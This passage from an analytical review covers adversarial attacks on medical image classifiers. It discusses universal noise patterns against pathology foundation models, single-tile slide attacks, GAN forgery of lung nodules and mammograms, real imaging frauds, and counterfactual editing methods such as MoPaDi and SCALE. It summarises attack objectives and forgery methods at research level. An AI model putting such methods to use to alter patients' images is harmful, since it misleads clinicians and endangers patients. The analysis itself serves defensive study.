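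To find out when noise becomes visible, they showed a medical doctor three tiles, each attacked at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5, and asked whether any noise was detectable. The estimated thresholds were 0.19 for noise made against the convolutional network and 0.13 for noise made against the transformer. These estimates are imprecise because they come from one doctor and three tiles. Still, both are around 100 times the highest strength in the table, so those attacks were very probably invisible.

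### One pattern against seven foundation models

Wang and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that transformers are inherently robust. Their seven main targets were all pathology foundation models built as vision transformers, and one fixed pattern degraded the performance of every one.

Most attacks push a classifier towards a wrong label. This one has no label in it. Write $f(x)$ for the features that a foundation model computes from tile $x$. Wang and colleagues looked for a single pattern $\delta$ that makes the features of clean and attacked tiles as dissimilar as possible:

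$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 20}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_i+\delta)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x_i+\delta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The limit of 20 is on a scale of 0 to 255. The pattern is the same for every tile, and the attacker does not need to know the diagnosis or even what the hospital uses the features for. Any classifier trained on clean features then receives features unlike those it learned from.

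Wang and colleagues optimised the pattern on UNI2-h with 900 tiles of colorectal tissue, which took about 13 minutes. At each step they hid about half of the pattern and ignored part of the model's internal signal, so that the result would not depend too much on the quirks of one model. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's features from unaltered tiles and tested it on attacked tiles from other patients.

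| | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Colorectal tissue, nine classes** | | |
| UNI2-h (used to make the pattern) | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| **Lung and colon tissue** | | |
| KimiaNet (convolutional) | 92.8% | 46.9% |
| CSCO (convolutional) | 83.1% | 20.0% |

Guessing among nine classes would be right 11% of the time, so the classifier built on UNI2-h kept almost nothing. Random noise within the same limit had a negligible effect. (The comparison is slightly generous to the attack. The random values were spread evenly between −20 and 20, while many of the pattern's values sat at the limits.)

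Virchow2 was the only model in which cancer type had more influence than hospital, yet its accuracy fell by more than 70 points under this attack. Resistance to hospital cues evidently doesn't protect a model, which counts against the idea that sensitivity to those cues and vulnerability to this attack are the same weakness.

The effect was smaller on whole slides. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, a system that answers questions about a slide, with a pattern optimised on its own image encoder. Its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. They say that the damage accumulates as the system combines tiles, but a five-point drop looks more like combining tiles partly diluted it. Accuracy fell further on some questions. For oestrogen receptor status, which helps predict whether a breast cancer will respond to hormone treatment, it fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

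The 2026 attack is roughly what the 2022 results would lead one to expect, because the 2022 claim that the transformer was "inherently robust" concerned very weak attacks. On a scale of 0 to 1, a limit of 20 out of 255 is 0.078, about 50 times 0.0015. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had also tried an ε of 0.1 on 450 kidney tiles. At that strength, projected gradient descent changed the answer on 61% of tiles for the transformer and 64% for the convolutional network, so the transformer's advantage had nearly gone. Adversarial training at 0.0015 did not help, with figures of 61% and 72%.

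Later work on defences routinely uses stronger attacks. For example, *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) reports results for attack strengths of 4/255 and 8/255. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) states that the studies favouring transformers had used attack methods developed for convolutional networks. When an attack targeted the model's internal features, an unnoticeable change could give one medical image the representation of a completely different one.

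### Is the pattern really invisible?

Wang and colleagues call their changes "visually imperceptible" and describe the attacked colorectal tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals. But they report "clear visual perturbations" when they added the same pattern to tumour tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Accuracy on those tiles fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points, depending on the model. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of this work, reported a drop of about 20% on that collection and did not mention visible changes.

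They report no reader study, so nobody knows how often a pathologist would notice the pattern. If the doctor's threshold of 0.13 is on a scale of 0 to 1, it equals 33 grey levels, and a change limited to 20 would be invisible. I would not rely much on that estimate, and a hospital shouldn't either, because it extrapolates from three kidney tiles. The people who made the pattern say that it shows on some tissue, which is better evidence.

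The pattern's appearance also counts against this view. With the contrast turned up, it shows a grid matching the squares into which the transformer divides the image, and dark structures that look like scattered nuclei. Wang and colleagues think the optimisation produces false nuclei because all these models give nuclei a lot of weight. They did not test this explanation, for instance by removing the nucleus-like structures and measuring how well the attack still worked. If they are right, one of the most effective "noise" attacks on pathology models works partly by imitating tissue.

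A pathologist would probably see these shapes as a faint, repeating texture rather than as real nuclei. Twenty grey levels is well below the usual contrast between a stained nucleus and its surroundings, and the same shapes would recur at the same positions in every tile.

Visible grain would undermine the claim that the attack could go unnoticed, but it would not necessarily make the classifier's error less clear. A pathologist can notice that an image is grainy and still diagnose it correctly.

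### Altering one tile in a thousand

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can also alter less of the slide. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, picked one tile at random from each slide, about 0.1% of the total, and changed its pixel values by at most 4 out of 255. They assumed that the attacker has the foundation model but knows nothing about the task, so they optimised the noise to move the slide's summary, $z$, as far as possible from its original value:

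$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;\|\hat z-z\|^2$$

Here $\hat z$ is the summary of the slide with the altered tile. They tried this on three models that summarise whole slides.

| | Tumour in lymph nodes: clean | Attacked | Kidney subtypes: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 84.3% | 63.6% | 96.4% | 89.8% |
| PRISM | 95.3% | 58.8% | 90.0% | 66.4% |
| TITAN | 98.3% | 50.9% | 94.5% | 81.7% |

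Liu and colleagues summarise the damage as a fall of up to 20%, but their detailed results, including these, show much larger ones.

Attention pooling may explain how one tile among a thousand could matter so much. In a plain average the tile would have a weight of 0.001, but attention pooling can give it far more. If 999 tiles score 0 and an attack raises the score of the remaining one from 0 to 7, its weight rises from 0.001 to 0.52 under the basic formula given earlier. This is only a plausible mechanism, because the three models combine tiles in more elaborate ways and Liu and colleagues did not separate the effect on the tile's features from the effect on its weight.

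Attacks succeeded more often on slides without tumour, which fits the rule that one positive tile makes a slide positive. When Liu and colleagues attacked eight tiles per slide, TITAN's accuracy on lymph nodes fell to between 36% and 38%. About 40% of the slides in that collection contain tumour, so a classifier that labelled every slide as tumour would score about the same. The attack seems mostly to cause false positives. It sometimes also hid a tumour, even when the altered tile was normal, which the rule doesn't explain.

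*Assessing the quality of whole slide images in cytology from nuclei features* cites work by Korpihalkola and colleagues in which changing a single pixel could reverse the automatic diagnosis of a slide. The change to that pixel may be too large to meet a small L∞ limit, but nobody will find it among billions of others.

Small random changes can also undo these attacks. When Liu and colleagues added random noise of at most one grey level to every tile after the attack, TITAN's accuracy on lymph nodes rose from 42.8% back to 98.5%. The adversarial noise evidently depended on precise pixel values. Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who plans for the extra noise.

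### When nobody can check the answer

Foote and colleagues argue that fragility matters even without an attacker, because compression, rescanning and differences in staining all change pixel values slightly. That would make invisible noise a problem for every hospital. The evidence for this is weak. Random noise had almost no effect on Wang and colleagues' seven models or the two Los Alamos detectors. Differences in scanners and stains do cause problems, as the hospital studies show, but they change an image's appearance systematically, and developers can measure them directly without an adversarial attack.

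So the danger comes mainly from someone who deliberately alters the image, and its severity depends on how people use the classifier's answer. Invisible noise is a clean test because the pathologist still sees the tumour, but this also limits the danger when a pathologist reads the slide too. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting disagreement between pathologist and software as the ultimate safeguard. The risk is greater if a laboratory uses software to decide which slides a pathologist reads first, or at all, or if pathologists defer to the software when they disagree with it.

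Some model predictions cannot be checked by looking at the image. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient will respond to a treatment, where an error might not be noticed until much later. Liu and colleagues' tasks include two of this kind, predicting oestrogen receptor status in breast cancer and predicting a mutation in the IDH genes in brain tumours, both from H&E images alone. Across four attack methods, CHIEF lost less than 2 percentage points on either task, TITAN lost 5 to 9, and PRISM lost 5 to 37.

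Even the smaller losses can matter. About 77% of the breast cancers were receptor-positive, so always answering "positive" would be right 77% of the time. TITAN scored 85.6% on clean slides and about 80% under attack, so noise in a single tile removed more than half of its advantage over that guess. A pathologist could not reliably determine receptor status from the same H&E slide and would need a separate laboratory test.

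## The view that forged tissue is the greater danger

A pathologist can still see a tumour that added noise hides from the classifier, and when the two diagnoses differ, someone has a reason to look again. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) make this argument about mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They add that an expert may notice if an attacker swaps in a completely different image, since it won't fit the patient's earlier scans and history.

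People who hold this view worry more about someone who edits the diagnostic part of the patient's own image. If the edit is good enough, the pathologist and the software make the same mistake, and each seems to confirm the other.

### Why agreement can mislead

Second opinions work because readers tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each reader, human or software, wrongly reports a tumour in a fraction $e$ of healthy patients, and the mistakes are independent. Suppose also that someone has forged a tumour in a fraction $f$ of healthy patients' images, and that the forgeries fool everyone. When $n$ readers all report a tumour in a healthy patient, the probability that forgery is the cause is

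$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)\,e^{n}}$$

With $e$ at 10% and $f$ at 1 in 1,000, this is about 1% for one reader, 9% for two and 50% for three. The forgery rate is invented and probably far too high, and real readers often misread the same difficult cases. Still, adding readers of the same file catches ordinary errors but not forgeries.

Training may not help much either. In *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, Chingarande (2026) points out that a doctor who diagnoses a forged tumour has reasoned correctly from false evidence, unlike a doctor who misses a subtle tumour, who has misread real evidence. In the terms used earlier, the doctor who diagnoses the forged tumour gets the image label right and the patient label wrong.

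### Lung nodules in CT scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest demonstration, adding and removing lung nodules in three-dimensional CT scans. A nodule is a small round mass, and a large one may be cancer. The method uses generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. A generator produces fake images, and a discriminator classifies images as real or fake.

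The two generators learned to fill a gap in a small block of a lung scan. One trained only on nodules 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it filled the gap with a large nodule. The other trained on nodules under 3 millimetres, so it filled the gap with tissue that looked more or less healthy. Both also received the surrounding image as input, which helped them match the patient's anatomy.

Three radiologists with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience then diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Mirsky and colleagues gave the same scans to the software that won a $1 million lung cancer detection competition in 2017.

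| | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules added: read as cancer, out of 30 | 29, 30, 30 | 30 |
| Nodules removed: read as healthy, out of 30 | 28, 27, 26 | 26 |
| Unaltered, with cancer: read as cancer, out of 10 | 9, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Unaltered, no cancer: read as healthy, out of 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |

Mirsky and colleagues write that the software was "fooled completely", but it still found cancer in four patients whose nodules they had tried to remove.

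These counts show that each radiologist shared the software's wrong diagnosis in at least 29 of the 30 patients with added nodules and at least 22 of the 30 with removed nodules. By contrast, the pathologist still recognised nearly all the tumours that the classifier missed under Foote and colleagues' noise attack.

The radiologists judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up.

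Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules and 87% of those with removed ones. Before the warning, the counts in the table correspond to 99% and 90%. (For removals before the warning, the paper's text gives 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. Those figures are closer to the share of individual removed nodules that the radiologists missed, which was 95%.)

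The warning helped against added nodules but did very little against removals. That makes sense, because a suspicious reader can closely examine a nodule that is there but not one that has been removed. In 30 judgements about removed nodules, the radiologists spotted the removal twice, and they reported five removals that had not happened. These numbers are small, though, as there were only five patients and three readers, so 60% is 9 readings out of 15.

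The quality of the forgery mattered too. When a program simply pasted real nodules from other patients into healthy scans, one radiologist who knew to look for fakes caught all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with CT-GAN, which they say succeeds nearly every time, but that success rate comes from readers who did not know to look for fakes.

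### Altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on mammograms from a group of 1,284 women, then built one generator to add signs of breast cancer and another to remove them. Among the test images that the classifier had originally got right, the alterations changed its answer on 42 of 44 with cancer and 209 of 319 without, or 69% overall.

The classifier was not very good. It originally recognised only 44 of the 74 cancer images, and it tended to label images "negative". This may partly explain why removing cancer worked so much more often than adding it.

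Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake, in a set with equal numbers of each. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered copy and the difference between them, and repeated the test on new images.

| Years of experience | Fakes caught, before training | After | Real images accepted, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
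| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved after the training, though Zhou and colleagues think it showed promise. The radiologist with 13 years caught more fakes and rejected even more real images than before, so he or she seems to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting fakes.

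This study supports a weaker conclusion than CT-GAN, though people often cite the two together. The radiologists judged only whether an image was real, so we don't know how many would have shared the classifier's wrong diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues also counted an altered image as "cancer" because the generator was meant to make it look like cancer, and they report no check by a radiologist that it did. If some of the images didn't, an expert could have caught the classifier's mistakes on them, just as with mistakes caused by noise.

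A newer experiment did ask for diagnoses. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how 17 radiologists from six countries read X-rays, half of them made by AI. Before anyone told them about the fakes, 41% of the radiologists noticed AI-generated images. Once they knew, they could tell real from fake 75% of the time on average. (Chingarande gives the 41% as a share of images, but RSNA gives it as a share of radiologists, and 7 out of 17 is 41%.)

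According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on real and fake images alike, so they usually diagnosed the conditions the fakes showed. However, these fakes were entire images made from scratch. Comparing them with a patient's earlier scans might expose them, but would not expose a small edit in the same way.

Radiologists' years of experience made no difference to how well they detected forgeries in this study. Chingarande goes too far in concluding that experts are no better than laypeople at judging whether a good forgery is authentic. The study did not test laypeople, 75% is well above guessing, and specialists in bones and joints did better than the other radiologists.

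A more important gap is that the radiologists in these experiments never saw the software's conclusions. The experiments show that doctors and software can make the same mistake, but not that a doctor becomes more confident when the software agrees. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* suggests that opaque software may increase automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which would make false agreement worse. This is plausible, but the forgery studies don't test it.

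### Who would gain, and whether anyone has tried

Mirsky and colleagues list several motives. Someone could add an injury to their own scan to claim on their insurance. A company could falsify its own research or sabotage a competitor's. An extortionist could alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones. An attacker could harm a patient by removing a tumour from a scan so that it goes untreated, or frighten a politician out of office by adding one. Zhou and colleagues also mention the temptation to obtain favourable clinical trial results, and RSNA raises the possibility of lawsuits over fabricated fractures.

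Most of these schemes work only if a person, such as a doctor, a judge or an expert assessing a trial, believes the image. Invisible noise can't achieve that, which is a good argument for worrying about edits. The exceptions are schemes against organisations that let software decide alone, where noise would be enough, and extortion, where any kind of change may work if it casts doubt on the archive.

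The attacker also has to reach the file before a doctor reads it. Hospitals usually keep scans in a central archive on an internal network. Outsiders sometimes get into such networks, and insiders already have access. Mirsky and colleagues tested one hospital with its permission and intercepted and manipulated scans there, using a medical dummy as the patient. This shows that the attack was possible in 2019, but a test of one hospital can't establish how common the weakness was then or is now.

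There seems to be no documented case of anyone using AI to alter a patient's diagnostic image for gain. The motives above are hypothetical, and Chingarande says the prevalence of such attacks is unknown. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that these attacks don't happen, because a successful forgery goes unnoticed and victims of extortion may keep quiet.

Chingarande answers the charge of speculation by arguing that precaution requires a plausible mechanism and severe enough harm, not documented harm at scale. This is a reasonable case for taking precautions, but it doesn't show that forged tissue is a *greater* danger than noise, since noise attacks also have a plausible mechanism. Ranking the two would require some idea of how often each occurs, which nobody has.

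### Simpler frauds

Known frauds are much cruder. *President of Radiology Services Company Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, 2022) describes a man who took about $2 million from public health insurers, mostly by billing for X-rays that his company never performed. About 151 of the services were for patients who had already died. During an audit, he forged reports and submitted the same X-ray image as several different ones, even for different patients.

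A suspected fraud in China also relied on copied images. *Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud* (Wang, 2024) reports that doctors allegedly invented hospital stays and that an ultrasound technician supported the false records with images of real patients from the hospital's database. Each false record brought in 5,000 to 8,000 yuan.

These cases support the objection that a criminal has easier options than forging tissue. A false bill needs only an image that roughly fits the claim, and an old one is often enough. Kurt Spear, who runs fraud investigations at the US insurer Highmark, worries about fabricated medical records. In the Becker's article *Fabricated medical records may be the real AI fraud threat*, he says that investigators used to rely on medical records to check whether a claim was valid, and now have to scrutinise the records themselves.

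Image generators could still make the old frauds harder to catch. The Ohio fraudster was exposed because he reused images, and a generator could have produced a new one every time. But this concern is about entirely synthetic images in insurance files, and has little to do with whether an edited slide would fool both a pathologist and a classifier.

### Altering the report instead

Another objection is that someone who can alter stored images could instead change "no tumour" to "tumour" in the report, which requires no machine learning. The typical archive that Mirsky and colleagues describe supports this objection, because it stores images and reports on the same server.

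The usual reply is that a false report contradicts the image, so anyone who opens the image can discover the fraud. Something similar happened in Wuxi, where a radiologist at the hospital noticed records that contained radiological diagnoses but no images (China Daily, 2024).

A second opinion based on the same file, however, won't expose an altered image, because the second doctor sees the same forged tumour and honestly confirms it. The first doctor wrote the report in good faith and will defend it. If the attacker acts before the first reading, as in Mirsky and colleagues' scenario, no report exists yet to contradict the image, and every later document will be based on the forgery.

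This is a good reply, but it only works if somebody looks at the image again. A surgeon who reads only the written report would be misled just as well by a false report, which is far easier to produce. The reply also assumes that nobody obtains new evidence. A repeat scan would expose an added nodule, and a biopsy might too, though by then the patient would have had an unnecessary procedure. A removed nodule is less likely to be discovered, because a patient with a clean result may not be tested again until symptoms appear.

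### From scans to slides

A forged image could do more damage in pathology than in radiology, because other doctors often rely on pathologists to check their findings. A doctor who sees a suspicious nodule on a CT scan can order a biopsy, but if the biopsy image is forged, there may be no further routine test. However, the laboratory still has the glass slide and can scan it again, whereas a radiologist would need the patient to come back.

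A slide is probably also harder to forge, because the fake would have to look right at every magnification a pathologist uses. In *Deepfakes for Histopathology Images* (2020), Alrasheed, Zachariah and colleagues argued that generating an entire fake whole-slide image is harder than manipulating a radiology scan, although a pathologist mistook some of their synthetic tiles for real ones. Image generators have improved a great deal since then.

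But an attacker could add a tumour without forging a whole slide. Hiding a tumour is harder because the attacker must remove every visible trace of it. Radiologists found removed tumours hard to detect in CT scans even after being warned, but such removals may be much harder to carry out on a slide. None of these studies asked pathologists to diagnose edited whole slides alongside a classifier, so the case for false agreement in pathology still depends on the analogy with CT.

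## The view that a classifier should follow the edit

A third group of researchers starts from the view that a classifier is missing something if its tumour score doesn't change when someone adds a convincing tumour to a slide. They edit images of tissue to find out what a classifier relies on, and they call the result a counterfactual image, because it shows how the tissue would have to look for the prediction to change. If the tumour score rises when the glands become crowded and irregular, they take it as a sign that the classifier uses the same evidence as a pathologist, but if it rises because the tile turned pinker, they have found a fault.

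Someone worried about forgery would call the first result a successful attack. Both groups can start from the same tile, use the same kind of image generator and get the same rise in the score.

### One optimisation with two names

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the two problems as one. Take an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ assigns to class $y$, and look for the nearest image $x'$ that it assigns to a different class $y'$:

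$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'\neq y$$

Here $d$ is a distance, such as the L2 norm. This version fixes the outcome and makes the change as small as possible, whereas the attacks described earlier fix the size of the change and maximize the loss. People call the result an adversarial example when the change is faint noise, and an explanation when it makes nuclei larger and darker.

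In 2018 Wachter and colleagues, working in a different field, proposed that a bank could explain a refused loan by telling the applicant that an income of £45,000, instead of £30,000, would have been enough. They accepted that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought that attacks used unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many inputs, and produced images that could not occur in the real world. Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Some attacks change only one pixel and still explain nothing, and printed adversarial images have fooled classifiers even when photographed with poor cameras. Browne and Swift think the difference is meaning, because an applicant knows what income is but the value of one pixel means nothing to anybody.

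Other work distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples in a similar way. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) requires a counterfactual explanation, by definition, to present the altered input in a form a person can understand. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) attributes to Freiesleben the view that adversarial examples are a subclass of counterfactuals.

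Pixels don't come with names, so anyone who wants an understandable change to an image has to force the search to produce one. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, do this by adding one component to an ordinary attack:

$$\min_{x'}\; L\big(F(x'),y'\big)+\lambda\, d(x',x)$$

The loss $L$ is now small when the classifier gives the target answer $y'$, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search is kept near the original. The new component is $F$, a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can create an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. Here $F$ adds a moderate amount of noise to the altered image and then removes it before the classifier receives the image. This cleaning also removes most faint adversarial noise, so the search has to find a change that $F$ will keep because it resembles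 the model's training images. Jeanneret and colleagues then run projected gradient descent with no limit on the size of the change. On photographs of faces, the attack adds or removes a smile, whereas the same procedure without $F$ would produce noise.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) also uses a diffusion model, but corrects the classifier's gradient with the gradient of an adversarially trained network, which exploits the robust features described earlier.

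Unlike a typical adversarial example, a counterfactual image has to look realistic, and a person has to be able to recognise what changed. A method can meet only the first condition if, for example, it makes a tile slightly pinker, which looks realistic but which a person may not notice.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, also object that using a generator to keep edits realistic explains one black box with another. A generator that has learned that tumours have dark nuclei will draw dark nuclei when asked for a tumour, whether or not the classifier uses them. Their own method works without a generator. They take a scan that the classifier labels healthy, find the most similar one that it labels diseased, and shift a small patch of the first towards pixel values that mattered in the second. They accept that the result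 may not look like any real disease, because an auditor would want to know if a meaningless smudge makes the classifier label a healthy brain scan as a tumour.

### Synthetic pairs and edited tiles

Pathology researchers first tried this with generative adversarial networks, the technique behind the forged lung nodules. In *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education*, Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues (2023) trained a network that generates a tile from a class label and a seed, a list of random numbers that sets the tile's general look. The same seed with two different labels gives a pair of tiles with a similar layout. Dolezal and colleagues then scored both tiles with a separate classifier and kept the pairs for which its answers matched the labels.

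For two types of lung cancer, the classifier matched the labels strongly on 31.1% of 1,000 seeds, weakly on 27.0% and not at all on 41.9%. Many of the strong pairs showed what a pathologist would expect, with glands in the adenocarcinoma and keratin, a tough structural protein, in the squamous cell carcinoma. But some strong pairs contained no tumour. Their tiles were realistic but differed in the amount of dead tissue or in an orange tint in the connective tissue, and no pathologist would base a diagnosis on either.

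An example from thyroid tumours shows how hard it can be to guess which features change a classifier's score. Dolezal and colleagues changed the label in only some layers of the generator, which altered only some features of the tile. Making the follicles (the round sacs that make up thyroid tissue) smaller and more uniform did not move the prediction towards the intended class, but a barely visible change inside the nuclei did. The tile also became pinker with that change, so the colour may have been responsible.

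Dolezal and colleagues also used the pairs for teaching. Six trainee pathologists classified 72.7% of real thyroid images correctly before a one-hour session and 79.0% afterwards. There was no comparison group, and they say the trainees might have improved simply by seeing more of the material.

These tiles never belonged to a patient. MoPaDi, which Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, developed, edits real ones. An encoder turns a tile into 512 numbers, $h$, and a diffusion model rebuilds the tile from those numbers together with a noise pattern computed from the original, which preserves much of the detail. To edit the tile, MoPaDi moves the numbers in the direction that most increases the classifier's raw score $g$ for the target class, and then rebuilds it:

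$$h' = h + 512\,\alpha\,\nabla_h\, g(h)$$

An attacker would use the same kind of gradient. MoPaDi applies it to features instead of pixels, with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and uses the diffusion model to turn the result into a tissue image.

When Žigutytė and colleagues edited images of normal colon towards tumour, three pathologists and a trainee saw the mucus-producing goblet cells disappear, while abnormal nuclei and disorganised growth appeared. Edits in the other direction reversed these changes. Under this view, both results are what we would expect with a good classifier. The lung results fit the view less well. At one setting, 98.8% of edited tiles switched to the opposite cancer type, but some tiles now classified as adenocarcinoma still had plainly squamous features, so the classification had changed before the tissue had fully changed.

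Žigutytė and colleagues also studied microsatellite instability, a build-up of DNA errors that affects how doctors treat colorectal cancer. Their classifier was mediocre at predicting it, with a mean AUROC of 0.73. Many of the edited tiles changed colour visibly, apparently because the classifier or generator had picked up differences between hospitals. To find out how much the colour mattered, they made two hybrids of each pair. One, $x_m$, had the edited structure with the original stain, and the other, $x_s$, had the original structure with the edited stain. Writing $g(x)$ for the score of image $x$, the contribution of structure is

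$$\phi_{\text{structure}}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(g(x_m)-g(x)\big)+\big(g(x')-g(x_s)\big)\Big]$$

The contribution of structure is the average effect of changing the structure under the old stain and under the new one, and the contribution of stain is the rest of the total change. For edits towards instability, the median score rose by 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from stain. Structure contributed more than stain in every patient, though stain transfer software does not separate colour from structure perfectly.

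They then tested the edited tiles on three more classifiers, built on the foundation models UNI2, CONCH and Virchow2. The predictions of all three shifted in the intended direction, so the effect wasn't due to a quirk of one network. However, all four classifiers were trained on the same slides, so they could all have learned the same misleading cue if the slides contained one.

### How SCALE edits a whole slide

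MoPaDi edits tiles one at a time, but the evidence for a diagnosis can be spread across a slide. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) carries an edit from tile to tile.

It begins like most slide classifiers. UNI2-h, the foundation model behind Wang and colleagues' noise pattern, extracts 1,536 features from each tile, and an attention-based classifier uses them to predict a label such as "normal" or "tumour".

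SCALE next uses a sparse autoencoder to find a concept to add. The autoencoder rewrites the 1,536 features as 12,288 strengths, most of them near or at zero. This resembles the sparse code in the Los Alamos detector, except that it describes features instead of pixels. Qin and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 141 million tiles from 32 groups of cancer patients. Each strength is a candidate "concept", and the ten tiles in which it is highest show what it stands for, such as gland formation or keratin. SCALE picks the concept that differs most between the two classes in the training slides, counting each tile in proportion to its attention. It isn't given any information about which concept ought to indicate a tumour, so if the classifier had learned to attend to a hospital's stain, it could in principle pick a stain concept.

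The steering step moves a tile towards the chosen concept. Let $c$ be the tile's list of strengths, $p$ the average list for the ten example tiles, and $h$ the tile's original features. SCALE computes

$$c'=(1-r)\,c+r\,p,\qquad h'=(1-\beta)\,h+\beta\,(Wc'+b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ convert strengths back into features. The usual settings are $r=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$. If the autoencoder reproduced the original features exactly, these settings would move the tile 9% of the way to the example, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

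A small step in features can still change the picture a lot, because a diffusion model draws new tissue from $h'$. It works on a window of 4 × 4 tiles. The four tiles in the middle receive the new image in full, and the ring around them is a blend of 10% new and 90% existing tissue. The window then moves to overlap the part the model has just drawn, so each new piece has to fit the previous one. When SCALE drew each window independently, the seams were obvious. In regions with 48 selected tiles, the extra jump in colour at the borders averaged 18.9 grey levels, compared with 3.7 when it drew the windows in sequence.

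SCALE edits the tiles with the most attention first. It then passes the new tissue through UNI2-h and the unchanged classifier to get a new score.

For whole slides edited from normal towards tumour, the mean tumour probability rose from about 0.02 to 0.72 after some 50 edited tiles, and to 0.99 after about 140. Qin and colleagues also tried other changes, using 134 slides in all. The amount of editing needed varied enormously:

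| Edit | Share of tissue tiles edited | Probability of target class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, growth pattern 4 to the more aggressive 5 | about 1% | above 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumour | about 6% | near 1 |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | about 25% | near 1 |
| Breast and lung, normal to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-positive to negative | 50% | near 1 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-negative to positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

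(HPV is the human papillomavirus, which causes some of these cancers.)

Qin and colleagues write that the score crossed 0.5 after "only" about 50 tiles. Each tile is 128 micrometres wide, so 50 of them cover about 0.8 square millimetres. If one positive tile makes a slide positive, the right answer changes with the first convincing tumour tile, and a classifier that needs dozens is following the edit rather slowly. Stranger still, the last row of the table shows that the classifier was only about 70% sure after SCALE had redrawn every tissue tile to look HPV-positive. Perhaps it relies on something SCALE didn't change, or perhaps the new tissue wasn't very convincing, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

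The design is also partly circular. The diffusion model draws tissue to match a set of UNI2-h features, which SCALE chose because they go with the target class, and the classifier then takes UNI2-h features from that tissue as its input. A rise in the score therefore reflects how well the diffusion model reproduced those features as well as how the classifier behaves. Kelly and colleagues' objection is especially strong here, and MoPaDi's check with classifiers built on other foundation models would have helped.

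### What the pathologists compared

An independent judgement of the tissue would avoid this circularity. Qin and colleagues asked six pathologists to assess 30 cases of colon, prostate, and head and neck tissue. Two pathologists assessed each case without knowing which method had produced which image, giving 60 judgements on each of two questions.

One question was which of three edited images looked most plausible. SCALE's image ranked first in 55 of 60 judgements (91.7%). The other two images came from weaker versions of SCALE. One version drew its windows independently and left visible seams. The other steered a single strength instead of the full list, which Qin and colleagues report often produced artefacts. Because the comparison included no genuine tissue, it shows that the full method's images look more plausible than those from the weaker versions, but not that they look real.

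The pathologists also judged whether the edited image or its source fitted the target class better, and they chose the edited image 58 times out of 60. This is good evidence that SCALE changes the tissue's appearance in the intended direction, and that pathologists can see the change.

The pathologists chose between two images and did not make a diagnosis, so their choices are much weaker evidence of how far the edit went. Suppose the source shows healthy colon and the edit makes the glands a little crowded. A pathologist asked which image looks more like carcinoma will choose the edited one, but might still report both as benign. So when the classifier labels the edited image "tumour" with a probability of 0.99, we don't know whether a pathologist would agree. Qin and colleagues say that experts accepted the images as realistic, which is a stronger claim than either question supports. Asking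 pathologists to diagnose each region in a mix of edited and real ones would settle both points.

### Changing one property at a time

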